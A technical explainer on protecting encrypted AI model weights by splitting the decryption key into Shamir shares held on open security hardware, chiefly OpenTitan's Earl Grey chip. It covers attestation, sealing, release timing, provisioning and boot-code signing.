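# Open-source roots of trust and RISC-V enclaves as holders of AI model key shares

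## Key shares, roots of trust and enclaves: the background

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that wants to keep its weights private stores them encrypted, so it has to guard one key, typically 256 bits long, instead of terabytes of data. It can then split that key into shares and put each share on a different kind of secure hardware, so that a thief who breaks one kind still cannot decrypt the weights. A share holder is a device or service that keeps one share and releases or uses it only under set conditions.

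Most of the hardware that could hold a key share today is proprietary and comes from Intel, AMD or Amazon. Open designs could serve as additional holders. OpenTitan is a security chip whose design anyone can read. Caliptra is a block that chip companies build into data-center processors. Keystone is software that creates protected areas on processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. Adding an open holder is worthwhile only if the attacks that break the proprietary holders don't also break it.

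### Why one guard is not enough

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual way to release the key to encrypted model weights. A protected program on a cloud server sends a key management service a signed statement of the code it is running. The service checks the statement and sends back the key. The service is the weak point, because someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account with the cloud company can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the service's access policy and decrypt them.

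The owner can close that hole by moving the key into protected hardware, but the key's security then depends on a single hardware design, which Xu, Dong and colleagues call a "central point of attack" in *TeeDAO* (2026). Two attacks from 2026 show that such designs do fail. XCA's *Mior* is a software-only attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. It lets a malicious hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines on a server) read and change their memory or forge their signed statements. *SKYFALL* leaks data from the same AMD machines through the processor's cache. Both attacks exploit features particular to AMD, so they would not have exposed a key share held on an Intel machine.

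Mixing vendors does not always help, because a single weakness, called a common cause, can break several holders at once. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory and drops writes, so the processor keeps reading old data. The attack works against both Intel and AMD because their memory encryption hides data without checking that it is current.

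The messaging service Signal already splits keys this way to protect its users' backups. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal spreads each user's secret across Intel hardware in Microsoft's cloud, AMD hardware in Google's cloud, and Amazon's Nitro system. An attacker has to break all three within the time it takes Signal to notice a flaw and replace the affected machines.

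### How secret sharing works

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the standard method for splitting a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it, while t − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. This is called a t-of-n scheme, and t is its threshold. For t = 2, each share is a point on a straight line, and it takes two points to determine the line.

Take a 2-of-3 scheme with the prime 17, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Let the key be 11. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line q(x) = 11 + 5x. The key is the line's value at x = 0, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

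- Holder 1 gets 11 + 5 = 16.
- Holder 2 gets 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4.
- Holder 3 gets 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9.

If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can recover the key. From x = 1 to x = 3 the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Subtracting 5 from 16 gives the value at x = 0, which is the key, 11. Holder 2 alone has the number 4. A key of 0 with a slope of 2 would produce that share, and so would a key of 1 with a slope of 10. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so a single share reveals nothing about the key, however much computing power its holder has. A real scheme uses a prime larger than any possible key, and a threshold t above 2 needs a curve of degree t − 1 instead of a line. A share is about as long as the key, so a share of a 256-bit key takes roughly 32 bytes.

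The owner can also renew the shares without changing the key. With a new slope of 2, the shares become 13, 15 and 0. A thief who stole the old 16 from holder 1 and later steals the new 15 from holder 2 will compute the wrong key, 0. As Shamir pointed out, stolen shares can be combined to recover the key only if they come from the same edition. Xu and colleagues build on this with a system that regularly refreshes shares and moves them away from hardware with known flaws.

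Papers differ on what t means. Connell and colleagues write t = 2 and n = 3 for a system that needs all three shares, because their t counts the broken holders the system can survive. In the convention used here, that is 3-of-3. It protects best against theft but is also the most fragile, since losing any one holder loses the key. Signal can accept that risk because most users' phones still have a copy of the secret. A lab with a 2-of-3 scheme could lose one holder and still recover the key, but a thief would need to break only two.

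Splitting a key into shares does not protect it at two points. The machine that makes the split holds the whole key while it works. The machine that runs the model must also hold the whole key, or at least the decrypted weights, because computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. Splitting therefore protects the key between the split and its release, after which only the security of the machine running the model protects the key and weights.

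### The hardware terms

A root of trust is a small chip, or a block inside a larger one, that verifies or measures the first code a machine runs, holds the device's secrets and signs statements about the system. Measuring code means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because nothing else produces evidence about them.

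An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated area of a general-purpose processor that runs a program while shutting out the operating system and the operator, though it does not protect the program from its own bugs. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main designs. One encloses a single program, as Intel's SGX does. The other encloses a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and protects it from the hypervisor. The main products of this second kind are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The model company Cohere runs customers' inference in confidential virtual machines, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

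Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of which device it is and what code it runs. An endorsement is the certificate by which a manufacturer or owner vouches for the key that signs such statements. A trust anchor, finally, is a piece of hardware whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume because nothing beneath it checks it. (Internet standards use the same term for a public key that a verifier has stored in advance.)

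### Keeping a share and running the model

A holder only has to store about 32 bytes, check a few signatures when a request comes in, and release the share or refuse. Intel's first SGX enclaves shared only about 128 MB of protected memory, according to Michaud and colleagues, but that is enough for millions of shares. Speed hardly matters, since a lab needs the key only when it loads the weights onto a server. Signal's complete recovery across three clouds takes 365 milliseconds. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it.

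A holder needs strong isolation for a long time. The share has to survive restarts and stay out of reach of an operator with physical access to the machine. The holder must also prevent an attacker from rolling it back to an earlier state, in which it might still accept a server that the owner has since banned. Signal's engineers put much of their design effort into preventing rollbacks, because a rollback would give an attacker more guesses at a user's PIN.

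Running the model is a different job. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes, all of it in use while the model generates text. This requires graphics processors or similar accelerators, so the protected area must include those chips, the main processor and the traffic between them. Commercial hardware can do this. *OpenPcc* (2026) serves language models on Intel TDX with NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, measured just under 1% added delay in a research prototype running a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

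A root of trust has a small processor and very little memory, so it can at most keep a share, and some weren't designed to do even that. An enclave on a large enough processor could in principle do either job.

### One attestation from start to finish

Before a holder releases its share, it has to know what it is releasing the share to. Birkholz and colleagues list the release of a model's decryption key among their standard uses of attestation. Vendors differ in the details, but many roots of trust, including the open ones, follow a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). In outline:

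1. During manufacture the chip receives or generates a random value, the unique device secret (UDS). A key pair follows from it by calculation, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs the public half. That certificate is the endorsement.
2. Each time the device starts, fixed code hashes the first piece of firmware and mixes the hash with the UDS. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives HMAC(UDS, H(firmware)) as one suitable formula, where H is a hash function and HMAC a one-way function with a key. The fixed code then blocks access to the UDS and hands the result to the firmware.
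3. The firmware's own key pair follows from that result. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE* the UDS key signs a certificate for the new key, with the firmware's measurements in it, and the device then destroys the private UDS key. Each layer of software does the same for the next, which builds a chain of certificates from the manufacturer down to the running program.
4. The share holder sends a random number to show that the answer is fresh. The program returns signed evidence that contains this number and a newly made public key.
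5. A verifier follows the chain up to a manufacturer's key that it already has. It compares the hashes with a list of approved values and applies its policy, for instance that debug mode is off.
6. If everything passes, the holder encrypts its share to the new public key. Once enough shares arrive, the program rebuilds the decryption key.

The second step gives changed code different keys, which is the principle behind DICE. Malware that replaces the firmware cannot compute the old firmware's keys, because it never has access to the UDS.

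The same exchange runs in the other direction when the owner first hands out the shares and wants to know that each holder is genuine. DICE has significant gaps here. The code that takes the first measurement does not measure itself, so a manufacturer who can update that code can do so without changing the device's keys. The Trusted Computing Group also allows for a manufacturer or owner who knows the UDS. Anyone who kept a copy of the UDS could compute the device's keys, since the other inputs are mostly hashes of code that an open project publishes. One of Google's provisioning schemes creates the UDS outside the chip and relies on the factory to destroy its copy. Another is safer because it mixes in randomness from inside the chip.

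If the storage key depended on the exact firmware code, a stored share could not be reopened after an update. Google's profile therefore offers a second key for storage that depends on who signed the firmware and leaves out the code's hash. However, anyone who has the firmware signing key can write an update that reads the share.

All the holders check the machine that receives the shares by the same kind of evidence. An attacker who can forge that evidence, as Mior allows on AMD and DDRop on Intel TDX, can collect every share at once, however different the holders are. Three holders that use the same outside verifier also depend on a single decision. Attestation identifies the software but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven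 ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection; none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting only a list of its own devices or by running its own endorser, both of which Birkholz and colleagues describe.

### Where a design can be open

"Open hardware" usually refers to only some of the layers on which a trust anchor depends.

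| Layer | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | The commands and protection modes of the processor |
| RTL (register-transfer-level code) | The digital logic, in source form |
| Firmware | What the device does with a share, and when |
| Physical design | The layout of gates and wires, analog parts, shielding against probes |
| Foundry process | How the factory turns the layout into silicon |
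| Provisioning | Who puts the first secrets and certificates into the chip |
| Signing keys | Who can approve new firmware or endorse a device |

RISC-V is open at the first layer, whereas outsiders who study Intel or Arm processors often have to reverse-engineer them. For the layers below, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists the RTL and firmware as open, and foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog parts and the first tests after manufacture as out of scope. The last two layers involve secrets, so they cannot be open in the way source code is. The important questions there are who has the keys and whether the owner can replace them.

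Published RTL does not by itself prove what a given chip contains. Several parties can build the same software from source and check that the results match bit for bit, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for enclave code, but there is no equivalent test for a chip. To turn RTL into a chip, engineers convert the code into gates, lay them out, add closed components and send the result to a factory, and a mistake or a deliberate change can enter at each step. Attestation cannot detect it, because the hardware in doubt is also what signs the statement. Open RTL lets outsiders find flaws in the design, which is an advantage over a closed chip, but the buyer still depends on the companies that made the chip for assurance that it matches the design.

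## OpenTitan: what a stand-alone open security chip can do with a key share

OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs roots of trust. Its first design to reach production, Earl Grey, is a separate chip with its own memory that sits on a circuit board beside the main processor. A key share stored on Earl Grey is not in the server's memory, so breaking Intel's or AMD's memory encryption does not expose it. An attacker has to break the chip itself or get it to release the share, for instance by using forged evidence from a server.

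### The Earl Grey chip

According to OpenTitan's datasheet, the main processor is Ibex, a 32-bit RISC-V core running at 100 MHz. The chip has 128 KiB of working memory, 1 MiB of flash, 32 KiB of read-only memory for the first boot code and 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory, which holds the root secret. Two copies of Ibex run the same instructions in lockstep. If a voltage glitch or a laser pulse disturbs one of them, their outputs differ and the chip raises an alarm.

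Ibex uses a coprocessor called OTBN (OpenTitan Big Number accelerator) for public-key cryptography. OTBN processes numbers 256 bits at a time and has 8 KiB of instruction memory and 4 KiB of data memory, according to its *Theory of Operation*. OpenTitan's *Registers* shows that Ibex can access only 3 KiB of the data memory; only OTBN can access the rest. According to OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN*, Ibex copies in a program and its inputs, starts the program and waits for the result. Ibex cannot stop the program or read OTBN's memory while it runs. OTBN has no cache and does not predict branches, so it lacks the features that Spectre-style attacks exploit on larger processors.

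Much of OTBN's design protects against physical attacks. According to OpenTitan's specification, its check codes detect any change of up to three bits in a 32-bit word. A counter of executed instructions lets Ibex detect when a fault has made OTBN skip one. OTBN also forces unused data paths to zero to reduce leakage through the chip's power consumption, and wipes its internal state after every operation.

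A separate block, the alert handler, collects alarms from the rest of the chip. It regularly tests the wiring to each source, as OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* describes. If software does not respond to an alarm in time, the hardware escalates and can shut down the key manager, which then overwrites its keys with random data.

The random-number generator is only partly open. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the entropy source covers the digital logic, which tests and conditions the raw noise. The chip maker has to supply the physical noise source, which is outside this block. If that source is bad, the one-time keys that protect a released share could be predictable.

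Earl Grey is far too slow to decrypt the weights themselves. *Assessing the Performance of OpenTitan as Cryptographic Accelerator* (Parisi, Musa and colleagues, 2024) reports that its AES block takes 72 cycles to process 16 bytes with a 256-bit key. At 100 MHz, that is about 22 megabytes a second, or 12.5 hours for a terabyte. Real speeds would be lower because Ibex has to move the data itself. In the paper's simulations of OpenTitan inside a larger research chip, the cryptographic blocks reached only 16% to 61% of their possible throughput.

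### Sealing the share

The owner checks the chip's certificates, then sends the chip the share, encrypted to a key that the chip has just made. The chip then seals the share, which means encrypting it for storage under a key that only this chip can derive, and only while it runs firmware from the right signer.

A hardware block called the key manager derives the storage key. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* sets out the steps, each of which uses the keyed hash function KMAC. In simplified form:

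1. Creator root key = KMAC(root secret; device identifier, life-cycle state, further factory secrets)
2. Owner intermediate key = KMAC(creator root key; owner secret, tag of the owner's first program)
3. Owner root key = KMAC(owner intermediate key; tag of the owner's kernel)
4. Storage key = KMAC(owner root key; version, key number, salt)

Each of the first three keys replaces the one before it, and the chip cannot return to an earlier key until it restarts. The first step uses the chip's life-cycle state, which records, for example, whether the chip is in production use or under test. Someone who switches a chip to a test mode therefore generally gets different keys.

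OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the key manager explains that the hardware runs this chain twice, once for attestation and once for sealing. The attestation copy changes with every firmware update. The sealing copy depends on who approves the firmware, so the share survives an update. The firmware's signer could therefore read the share, as with Google's DICE profile.

The version number in the last step protects against someone reinstalling old firmware. Each firmware release carries a maximum key version, and the key manager will not derive any key above it. If the owner fixes a serious bug and raises the maximum from 1 to 2, the new firmware can still open the old share, reseal it under version 2 and erase the old copy. An attacker who then reinstalls the buggy firmware cannot derive the version 2 key.

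### Releasing the share

Earl Grey has no network port. It communicates over USB and simple board-level links such as SPI and I2C, so a host computer has to relay its messages. The host can block a release, but it cannot read the share or alter the evidence unnoticed. A release could go as follows:

1. A model server asks for the share. The chip sends it a random number and gets back signed evidence, certificates and the server's new public key, as in the attestation described earlier.
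2. The chip hashes each certificate, and OTBN checks the signatures one by one up to a manufacturer's key that the owner has stored in the firmware.
3. Ibex applies the owner's policy, for instance that the server is one of the owner's machines.
4. The key manager passes the storage key directly to the AES block, which decrypts the share. Software never sees the storage key, though Ibex does see the share.
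5. OTBN makes a one-time key pair and combines it with the server's public key to get a shared secret. The chip encrypts the share under that secret, signs the reply and erases its unencrypted copy.
6. The firmware records the release in flash.

The datasheet lists several timers but no calendar clock, so the chip cannot check by itself whether a certificate has expired. The owner could instead send it signed, numbered lists of banned machines, and the firmware could reject any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted. The chip would store that number in its own flash, so an attacker who controls the host could not reset it by restoring an old copy of the disk.

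### How long a release would take

The table below gives estimates based on published cycle counts. They assume 8 KiB of evidence and certificates, four signatures to check, and the standard elliptic curve P-384 throughout.

| Operation | Million cycles | Milliseconds at 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the evidence and certificates | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Verify four signatures | 4.30 | 43.0 |
| Agree on a secret with the server (two curve multiplications) | 3.27 | 32.7 |
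| Sign the reply | 1.70 | 17.0 |
| Total | 9.5 | about 95 |

The counts come from OpenTitan's simulator of OTBN, and the figure for verifying a signature comes from a single test. The developers expect the numbers to change as they optimise the code and add protections. Protections can add a lot of computation. To make attacks harder, the routine for P-256, a smaller standard curve, runs its inner loop 320 times where 256 would otherwise be enough.

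Sending 8 KiB also takes at least 66 milliseconds over I2C at 1 megabit a second, or about 5 milliseconds over USB. A release should therefore take between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, plus some time for Ibex to read the certificates and copy programs into OTBN. If a thousand servers restarted together, one chip would need a few minutes at most to serve them all.

Memory is not a problem either. The evidence, the decoded certificates and the program's working data might take 32 KiB, a quarter of the RAM. A list of 5,000 approved machines, at 32 bytes each, would take about 156 KiB of flash.

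### Keeping the share on the chip

Once a server receives enough shares to rebuild a key, it has that key permanently. Elliptic curves allow an alternative called partial decryption, in which each holder uses its share in a calculation and sends back only the result.

Let G be a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible for today's computers. The owner picks a secret number s, splits it into shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ with Shamir's method, and publishes P = sG. To encrypt the weights key, the owner picks a random number r, stores R = rG beside the encrypted weights, and encrypts the weights key under a hash of rP. Since rP = rsG = sR, anyone who can compute sR can recover the weights key.

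Holders 1 and 3 each receive R and send back s₁R and s₃R. In a 2-of-3 scheme the server combines them as

sR = (3·s₁R − s₃R) / 2.

In the small example from the background section, the secret was 11, holder 1 had 16 and holder 3 had 9, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Let R be 4G. Holder 1 computes 16 × 4 = 64, which is 13 modulo 17, and returns 13G. Holder 3 computes 9 × 4 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17, and returns 2G. The server combines these answers using (3 × 13 − 2) / 2 = 37 / 2, which is 10 modulo 17. The result, 10G, equals 11 × 4G, the secret times R. On a real curve, the server could not work out either share from these answers.

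This requires one more curve multiplication on Earl Grey, which takes about 16 milliseconds on P-384. The chip still has to check the evidence and encrypt its answer, because an eavesdropper with two answers could also compute sR.

The owner gains more from partial decryption when the split secret protects many models. If each model has its own secret, the gain is small, because a thief who controls an approved server gets that model's key either way. If one secret protects twenty models, a thief who collects two raw shares can decrypt all twenty. With partial decryption, the thief can decrypt only the models for which the holders answered a request, and the holders can limit and log those requests.

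Partial decryption also makes better use of the hardware. The key manager can send a key k directly to OTBN without exposing it to Ibex, but it can only send keys it has derived itself, and a share comes from outside. The firmware could therefore store the difference s₁ − k instead of the share. An OTBN program would add k back and multiply R by the sum, so Ibex would handle only the difference, which is useless without k. This protects the share from a bug that leaks Ibex's memory, but not from malicious firmware, because Ibex controls which program OTBN runs.

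### The missing firmware

The chip comes with none of this release logic. In current products, it verifies boot code and proves a device's identity. OpenTitan supplies the boot code, tests and a cryptographic library with the usual elliptic-curve, RSA and hash functions. The chip specification, parts of which predate the silicon, mentions no operating system and only proof-of-concept applications.

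A lab would have to write the code that communicates with the host, stores the share, applies the policy and handles updates and bans. AES-GCM, a common mode that encrypts data and detects changes to it, also needs some software, because the hardware does only the encryption. The riskiest part is the code that reads certificates and evidence, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each have their own formats and the data comes from machines that may be hostile. Ibex can run this code in a restricted mode with limited access to memory, which would limit the damage from some of its bugs.

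An OpenTitan holder adds the most independence when it checks the server's evidence itself, with code that the other holders do not use. Leaving this work to an outside verifier would make the firmware much smaller, because the chip would have to check only one signature confirming that the server passed. But if other holders used the same verifier, a single fault in it could affect all of them.

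### Compared with a hardware security module

The conventional device for this job is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them on request. Banks and certificate authorities use rack-mounted HSMs that can make thousands of signatures a second, while Earl Grey could make about 140 a second on the P-256 curve.

Smaller HSMs built into microcontrollers are closer to Earl Grey in speed. Microchip's *12.2 Performance* lists 2.9 milliseconds to produce a P-256 signature and 8.5 milliseconds to check a P-384 signature, with the HSM running at 150 MHz. Simulated cycle counts for Earl Grey come to 7.0 and 10.8 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The difference hardly matters for releasing a few shares a day.

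Certification matters more. Rack HSMs usually have a certificate under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, often at level 3 of 4. OpenTitan's designers built the entropy source to meet US and German requirements, but that is a design goal for one block of the chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) cites test coverage above 90% and more than 40,000 tests a night, and mentions no certificate for the finished chip. Even if the chip were certified, its certificate would not cover a lab's own release firmware.

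Rack HSMs also protect better against someone opening the device. Many have a case with sensors that erase the keys when anyone breaks in, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Earl Grey's alarms work only while the chip is running. An attacker who steals the chip can try to read its memory with laboratory equipment and no time limit, and the only remaining protections are the scrambling of the stored secrets and the chip's physical construction. A lab could put the chip in a tamper-sensing case, but it would have to build that too.

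Earl Grey's advantage is that outsiders can inspect its logic and boot code, while most HSMs are closed. That may be changing. *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, 2026) reports that Microsoft has announced open-source technology for its own HSM chips. For now, a lab that already has a good HSM would do better to add an OpenTitan chip as another key-share holder than to replace the HSM.

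### Where OpenTitan stands

Google announced on March 4, 2026 that OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were shipping in Chromebooks on sale to the public. It expected to deploy the chip in its data centers later that year. lowRISC (2026), the non-profit that maintains the design, repeated that plan. By early December, neither organization appeared to have confirmed the deployment. The Chromebooks had come later than planned. In *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025), heise had expected them in 2025.

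Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) already listed OpenTitan among the projects behind the Titan chips in its servers. Given the 2026 announcement, this probably refers to shared design work. According to the entry, Titan sits between a server's boot flash and its main processors, where Google uses it to prove the machine's identity and block revoked firmware. Even a completed deployment in this role would therefore be little evidence of how well OpenTitan can hold key shares.

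A second-generation chip, Earl Grey 2, is in development, mainly to support ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the US standards for signatures and key exchange that should withstand quantum computers. The first chip can already check its boot code with a quantum-resistant signature, but its cryptographic library has only elliptic curves and RSA for protecting a share in transit. Someone who recorded the encrypted shares today could decrypt them with a future quantum computer and rebuild the weights key.

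OpenTitan's datasheet for the new chip gives a target speed of about 150 MHz, 2 MiB of permanent storage, and 32 KiB of data memory for OTBN, up from 4 KiB. OTBN needs the extra memory because a single signature at ML-DSA's highest security level takes 4,627 bytes, which is more than 4 KiB. The chip will also support CHERIoT, a variant of RISC-V in which the hardware checks that each pointer stays within its assigned memory, which would help protect the code that reads certificates. Partial decryption will be harder to carry over to ML-KEM, which has no equally simple way to split a decryption among several holders.

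The project is also developing versions to go inside larger chips. OpenTitan's *Since 2018* records that the company Rivos finished a design based on one of them, Darjeeling, in October 2025. Another, Peppermint, is for wearables and other small devices, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). For a lab that wants to test a chip as a key-share holder, the stand-alone Earl Grey is the better starting point, and lowRISC has a developer board for it, the Voyager-1.

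## How an OpenTitan chip is made, provisioned and signed

A lab that stores a key share on an Earl Grey chip relies on the companies that turn the published design into silicon, write the first secrets into it and sign its boot code. Any of them could weaken the chip without leaving a trace in the source code. OpenTitan's documents divide the work between two roles. The Silicon Creator is the company, or group of companies, that manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Silicon Owner, which here would be the lab, signs the firmware that runs on the finished chip.

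### From source code to silicon

lowRISC hosts the project in Cambridge, England. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) names the other partners as Nuvoton, ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, Rivos, Seagate, Western Digital, Winbond and zeroRISC. Together they publish the RTL, the code that tests it, integration guidelines and reference firmware. By March 2026 more than 275 people had contributed code, according to Google. zeroRISC also sells firmware and services for such chips, as eeNews Europe reports, so a lab would not have to write its release firmware alone.

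Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, produces the chip under the name NPCR1, according to Antmicro (2026), which makes simulation software for it. Nuvoton's announcement, published by lowRISC (2024), describes years of joint development with Google but does not identify who drew the physical layout or who packages and tests the chips.

The foundry and the process node do not appear to be public either. Google writes that Nuvoton fabricates the chip, but Nuvoton's own factories process 6-inch wafers. Factories that use such wafers usually run old processes with large features, so an outside foundry may well make this part. The chip also contains flash memory, which the hardware designer Andrew Huang writes has not been able to shrink below 40 nanometres (*Baochip-1x*, bunniestudios). If that holds here, the process is 40 nm or coarser. A lab that needs a firm answer would have to ask Nuvoton.

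### What the factory adds to the open design

The RTL describes only the digital logic, so the chip maker has to add standard cells (a library of ready-made gates), memory arrays, input and output pads, and analog circuits. The foundry or other suppliers normally design these parts and keep them confidential. The most sensitive one in Earl Grey is the analog sensor top, which handles the sensors that detect tampering.

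*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) adapts Earl Grey for the researchers' own silicon. It leaves out the analog sensor top, replaces the fuse memory with a mask ROM and works around the possible lack of flash. The result is good enough for research on the digital design. As a key-share holder, however, it would have no analog tamper sensors, and its mask ROM could not store a secret unique to one device because the contents are the same in every chip.

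A chip maker could open more of the layers by choosing an older process. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists open-source foundry design kits from SkyWater at 90 and 130 nm, IHP at 130 nm and GlobalFoundries at 180 nm. Newer processes mostly come with closed kits.

Some of the open logic protects secrets stored in the closed memories. OpenTitan requires the chip to scramble the secrets it keeps in flash and in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, so someone who reads out the memory array does not get them directly. There is no similar protection against a bad analog sensor. If a supplier tuned one to miss certain voltage glitches, the digital logic would receive no alarm from it. Earl Grey 2 will depend more on closed memory than the first chip does, because OpenTitan plans to replace both the flash and OTP memory with a single resistive memory whose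 vendor also supplies the error correction.

### Writing the first secrets

A new chip passes through a series of life-cycle states, which it records in OTP memory and cannot reverse. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* gives the order:

1. The chip leaves the foundry in the RAW state, in which almost nothing works. A secret token, the same for every device, opens it for testing.
2. In the TEST_UNLOCKED state the factory can use all debug and test functions. It writes the public keys for checking boot code, and further tokens, into OTP memory. The hardware prevents it from writing the root secret yet. The factory can lock the chip again before sending it to another site.
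3. Another token moves the chip to the PROD (production) state, which switches off debugging and testing.
4. The factory now personalizes the chip, which means giving it its root secret and identity. After this step, software can no longer read the root secret.

The order protects the root secret, because it arrives only after the debug functions have gone.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two ways the factory can personalize a chip. In self-generation, the chip makes its own secrets and exports only a public key. In injection, which is faster, a separate appliance makes the secrets and loads them into the chip. The certificate fields that OpenTitan specifies do not record which method the factory used, so a lab has to ask.

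Injection is riskier, because someone who kept a copy of the root secret and also knew the Silicon Creator's other secrets might be able to impersonate the chip. That person still could not open a stored share, because the storage key also depends on an owner secret, which the chip generates at random when the lab takes ownership.

The Silicon Creator can later reopen a faulty chip for diagnosis by moving it to a state called RMA, after the usual term for returned goods. Each chip has its own RMA token, which the factory encrypts to a key held in an offline HSM in OpenTitan's reference process. Before the chip enters RMA, the hardware erases the owner's flash. The change of state also makes the old storage key inaccessible. A lab can rule out RMA by ordering chips in a state called PROD_END, from which they cannot enter it. The lab then loses the chance to have a failed chip diagnosed, which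 seems acceptable for a device whose only valuable content is a key share.

A chip in PROD_END can still be sabotaged. A command can move the chip from any manufacturing state to SCRAP, which disables it permanently, and OpenTitan does not require the owner's consent. An attacker who can send this command can destroy the key share without learning it, which is another reason to avoid a threshold that requires every holder's share.

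### Who endorses the device

At the end of personalization, the Silicon Creator's certificate authority signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. The certificate contains the chip's identifier, its operating mode and the hashes of its first two boot programs. OpenTitan also allows a self-signed certificate, which the buyer checks against a registry of genuine devices.

The holder of the endorsing key for the chips now on sale does not appear to be public. OpenTitan's specification names only the role, and neither Google's nor Nuvoton's announcements identify the company that fills it. As heise pointed out, whoever owns the root certificate controls the chain of trust, even when the chip is open. Someone who stole or misused the endorsing key could certify a program that only imitates an Earl Grey chip, and a lab that checked only the certificate would load its key share into that program.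 The certificates have no expiry date, so the lab also needs a way to learn which ones have been revoked.

The lab can limit this risk to the day it enrols the chip by doing so with the chip physically in hand and signing the chip's owner identity with its own certificate authority, which OpenTitan explicitly supports. The lab's systems can then rely on the lab's certificate, so a later theft of the Silicon Creator's key would not let anyone add a fake device to the lab's list. Enrolment in person does not help if somebody swapped the chip before delivery.

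### Who signs the boot code

An Earl Grey chip starts in four stages. Each stage up to the bootloader checks the signature on the next before running it.

| Code | Who approves it | Can it change after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|
| ROM | Silicon Creator, before fabrication | No |
| ROM_EXT (ROM extension) | Silicon Creator | Yes, with the Silicon Creator's signature |
| Bootloader | Owner | Yes, with the owner's signature |
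| Kernel and applications | Owner | Yes, with the owner's signature |

A flaw in the ROM or the hardware logic is permanent in every chip, as MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues note in *MJOLNIR* (2026). The designers therefore kept the ROM simple and moved most of the early boot work into ROM_EXT, which the Silicon Creator can repair.

OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how the ROM checks that code. OTP memory has room for four elliptic-curve keys and four keys for SLH-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. One slot of each type is for testing and returns, and the other three of each type are for normal use. The factory locks the keys, but the chip can still mark a slot as revoked if someone steals the matching private key.

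The security of a key share depends on ROM_EXT, which runs before the owner's firmware every time the chip starts. ROM_EXT checks the owner's signature and sets the values from which the key manager derives the storage key. A malicious ROM_EXT could skip the check and set the same values as before. It, or any program it starts, could then derive the same storage key and open the share.

This attack would require the Silicon Creator's signing key and a way to install the code on the lab's chip. The ROM measures ROM_EXT before running it, so the chip's attestation would show the new hash. A lab that checks the attestation regularly would notice the change, though possibly after the share had leaked.

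### What ownership transfer changes

Many security chips accept new firmware only if the manufacturer signs it too. Ownership transfer removes that requirement. Google presents it as a way to "move away from co-signing" and let owners control when they update.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* and a separate draft protocol differ on details such as key types. In the draft, the owner has several keys. The owner key signs the chip's configuration, an unlock key allows changes, an activate key makes them final, and application keys sign firmware. A lab would take over a new chip like this:

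1. The current owner, perhaps the manufacturer, sends the chip a signed unlock command. The command can name the lab's public key, so that only the lab can take the chip.
2. The lab writes a configuration containing its own public keys and signs it with its owner key.
3. The lab installs firmware signed with one of its application keys, and restarts the chip.
4. If the firmware starts correctly, the lab signs an activate command. The chip then replaces the old configuration and locks itself to the lab.

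The unlock and activate commands contain a random number that the chip changes after each successful command, so replaying a recorded command fails. In a less strict mode, the unlock command lets anyone claim the chip, so using that mode is unwise when the chip is sent by post.

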